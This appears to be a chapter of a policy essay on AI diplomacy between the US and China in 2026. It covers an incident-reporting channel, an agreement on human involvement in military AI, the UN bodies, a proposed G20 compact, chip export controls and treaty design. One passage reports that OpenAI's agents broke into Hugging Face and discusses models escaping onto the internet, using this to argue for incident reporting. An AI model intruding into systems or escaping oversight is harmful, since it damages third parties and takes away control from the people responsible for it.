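Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington in late September 2026. Their governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which match almost word for word, except that the Americans wrote "super intelligence" where the Chinese wrote "AI". The two governments also agreed to speed up work on communication in military crises, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

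*Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) points out that the U.S.-China summit produced no formal AI agreement. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wants a channel through which each government could quickly warn the other if something goes badly wrong with one of its models. This would be a modest step, and *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that nobody has said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

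Without an agreed threshold for reporting, the two governments might not use the channel when they most need it. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, they caused little economic damage, and American officials could have argued that Beijing didn't need to know. If the agents had reached a Chinese power company, a warning within the hour could have kept China from treating the intrusion as an American attack. The two governments should therefore agree to report any model that escapes onto the internet, without waiting to learn where it will go.

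A communication channel also has to work when relations are bad. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Regular test messages between technical staff would help, because officials are more likely to answer people they already know.

The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Before the meeting, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump said afterwards that it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but that he and Xi "didn't get into the definition".

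Bessent gave a more definite account of the military talks in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), describing an agreement that neither side would launch a major military operation without human involvement. That would extend the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons to other forces. But Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the agreement will work. "Involvement" could mean that a general weighs each strike or that a clerk approves a list of 400 targets, and neither country could see which the other was doing.

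### China's position

Xi Jinping set out China's approach in Shanghai in July. Xinhua's *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance* (2026) reports that he wants AI to always remain under human control. He also called for open-source development, a recognised role for the United Nations, and help for poorer countries, and urged governments to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI. He was almost certainly referring to American chip controls, although the summary names no country.

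China also wants its own institution. In the same month, Xi announced the creation of a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. *Riding the wave of innovation* (Xiong, 2026), an article from China's state news agency, calls the organization "a public good for improving global AI governance".

In *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, Xi (2026) asked "How to get along with thinking machines?" and how to ensure security once algorithms take part in decisions. American supporters of pacing ask similar questions. The two governments' positions also overlap on human control and on incidents. They differ on open models, which many Western safety proposals would restrict, and on which forum to use, since the UN gives China's many partners in the developing world more influence than a club of American allies would.

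Trump is currently more openly hostile to international rules than Xi. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasts their positions at Shenzhen. But Xi gives up little by promising to keep AI under human control, because the promise does not commit China to letting foreign inspectors into its data centres. China is also behind in the AI race, so it has more to gain from a rule that slows the leading country.

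### Safety institutes and the United Nations

The treaty that Scholefield and colleagues propose would build on institutes that already exist. Nine countries and the EU, but not China, launched an international network of these institutes in November 2024. The members share methods and test models together, but they have no authority to stop a model or give any other order. They also can't be sure of seeing American models. Britain's institute reportedly had no access to Mythos 5.1 before its release, although Britain is a close American ally.

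The UN General Assembly created two bodies in August 2025. A panel of 40 scientists reports on what researchers know about AI's risks and benefits, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments together each year. Both deal only with civilian AI, and neither can make binding rules. The panel may still be useful, because governments are unlikely to agree on a limit while they dispute the danger. Climate scientists have reported to governments in a similar way since 1988, though emissions kept rising for decades.

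The Council of Europe opened a binding convention on AI, human rights and democracy for signature in 2024. It doesn't require members to apply it to national security, so it leaves out much of what worries rival states about each other.

### The Manchester Compact

Britain hopes to get further through the G20, whose members include the United States, China, India and the EU. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham said that people must remain able to direct advanced AI. His proposed Manchester Compact would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026). The Cabinet Office's *Manchester to host world leaders at the 2027 G20 Summit* (2026) states that leaders are due to meet in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027.

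The list of topics is sensible, and it overlaps with what Washington and Beijing have already discussed. But G20 leaders decide by consensus, and their declarations are not binding. In Shenzhen, Trump said of strong regulations on superintelligence, "Frankly, I won't allow that." Politico, as summarised by the Greek news site Enikos, lists American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a tight timetable among the obstacles. Even on that timetable, developers could release several generations of models before the leaders meet.

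Burnham's government also wants international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law at home, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Waiting avoids driving developers away, the fear in the licensing example. But a government that already requires incident reports can show others that the rule works, and Britain would arrive in Manchester without that evidence.

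If consensus fails, a smaller coalition could still sign an agreement. Britain, the EU, Japan and Canada have few frontier developers, but they are large markets, and Dutch and Japanese companies make much of the equipment for producing advanced chips. Under a certification scheme, these advantages would give them influence over countries that stayed out.

### Chip controls and cooperation

On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips. The new measures cover overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. The most advanced chip China may buy is NVIDIA's second-tier H200, and it needs a licence to do so.

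Supporters say the controls make cooperation safer. If China has fewer chips, American developers can slow down without losing their lead, which is why Amodei combines pacing with tighter controls. The controls also give Washington something to trade. Bessent sees no contradiction and told CNBC that the rule about human involvement in military operations has "nothing to do with competition".

Critics reply that China has little reason to accept limits from a country that is trying to keep it behind. Beijing would see a freeze at current levels much as Moscow saw the Baruch Plan, as a demand that it open its facilities while the other side kept its advantage. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that experts see room to cooperate on shared weaknesses such as cybersecurity, despite the rivalry and American accusations that China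 steals AI technology.

The controls may also weaken the best way to verify compliance with a future treaty. Bessent reports that China has ordered few H200s because it is building its own supply chain, though he thinks it is "probably many years behind". If China succeeds, inspectors could no longer start from NVIDIA's and TSMC's sales records. American officials were just as confident in 1946 that their nuclear monopoly would last, but it ended in 1949.

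Export controls and agreements can probably coexist, as they did during the Cold War. From 1949 to 1994 the United States and its allies restricted sales of advanced technology to communist countries, and during that time Washington and Moscow signed a partial test ban and several missile treaties. However, those treaties limited both sides. The sensible course is to keep the controls for now but state publicly the conditions for relaxing them. For example, the United States could license better chips for Chinese data centres that allowed location checks and usage meters. The offer would be worth most while China still needed the chips.

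### The case against expecting agreement

Sceptics think AI lacks the features that made arms control possible. A state can store a missile for decades and hope never to use it, whereas AI earns money, speeds up research and improves weapons, so a state that holds back gives up these benefits every day. Private companies do most AI development, and no event has yet frightened governments as Hiroshima or the Cuban missile crisis did.

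Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, formalises this argument. He describes a "structural tragedy", which is essentially a prisoner's dilemma with many players and no easy way to enforce restraint. In the models he draws on, more actors make the problem worse because each bears a smaller share of the harm it causes. He compares AI with successful cases of arms control on eight dimensions and judges conditions for AI less favourable on most of them. On his index of severity, governing transformative AI scores worse than climate change, nuclear weapons or bank runs. He illustrates the pressure with the war in Ukraine, where both sides rapidly expanded their use of drones despite international talks on governing such weapons.

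The mathematics is sound, since Dasdan had it checked by computer. The scores are less reliable, because he assigned the ratings that go into them and calls the index heuristic. The drone war is also an especially hard test, because armies at war seldom agree to limit a weapon that works, whereas the United States and China are not at war.

Dasdan's own framework also allows for agreement. A shared fear of disaster can change the payoffs so that each government prefers restraint if it trusts the other, as in the earlier game between two companies. Repeated dealings can also sustain cooperation, though he does not work out the effect of false alarms. There are also few actors for now, since two governments have authority over nearly all the leading developers. The case for pessimism gets much stronger if cheaper training or published weights give twenty countries the same abilities.

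### Starting narrow and waiting for others

In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union could not agree on inspections for a complete ban on nuclear tests, so they banned tests in the air, in space and under water, which each could detect from outside, but not underground. An AI agreement could begin the same way, with incident reports and a promise to keep AI out of nuclear launch decisions, then add limits on training as inspectors learned how to check them. But governments might stop after the easier measures, as more than 30 years passed after the 1963 ban before states adopted a treaty against underground tests.

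A treaty can also be written to take effect only once enough states have joined, which removes the risk of going first. In the earlier game with a chance of disaster, a player that paced alone got −1.5, while one that raced alongside its rival got −0.5. If neither player is bound until both ratify, signing early leaves a player no worse off than racing. This condition doesn't stop a player from ratifying and then cheating, so the treaty would still need inspections.

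The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricts chemicals that damage the ozone layer. It came into force only after at least 11 states, accounting for two thirds of the world's consumption of those chemicals, had ratified it. It began with partial cuts, which members later turned into a phase-out, and it restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out. Every UN member eventually joined. The treaty is an imperfect precedent for AI because industry could replace the chemicals at a tolerable cost, while nobody has a substitute for a frontier model.

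The condition for an AI treaty to enter into force has to be neither too weak nor too strict. The 1996 treaty against all nuclear tests requires 44 named states to ratify it and is still not in force, partly because the United States and China have not ratified it. An AI treaty could require ratification by those two countries and perhaps a few that control the chip supply chain. Negotiators would have to work out how to include Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips but has no seat at the UN, and which China would not accept as a state. Taiwan joined the World Trade Organization in 2002 as a "separate customs territory", and an AI treaty might need a similar formula before anyone could count Taiwan's chips.
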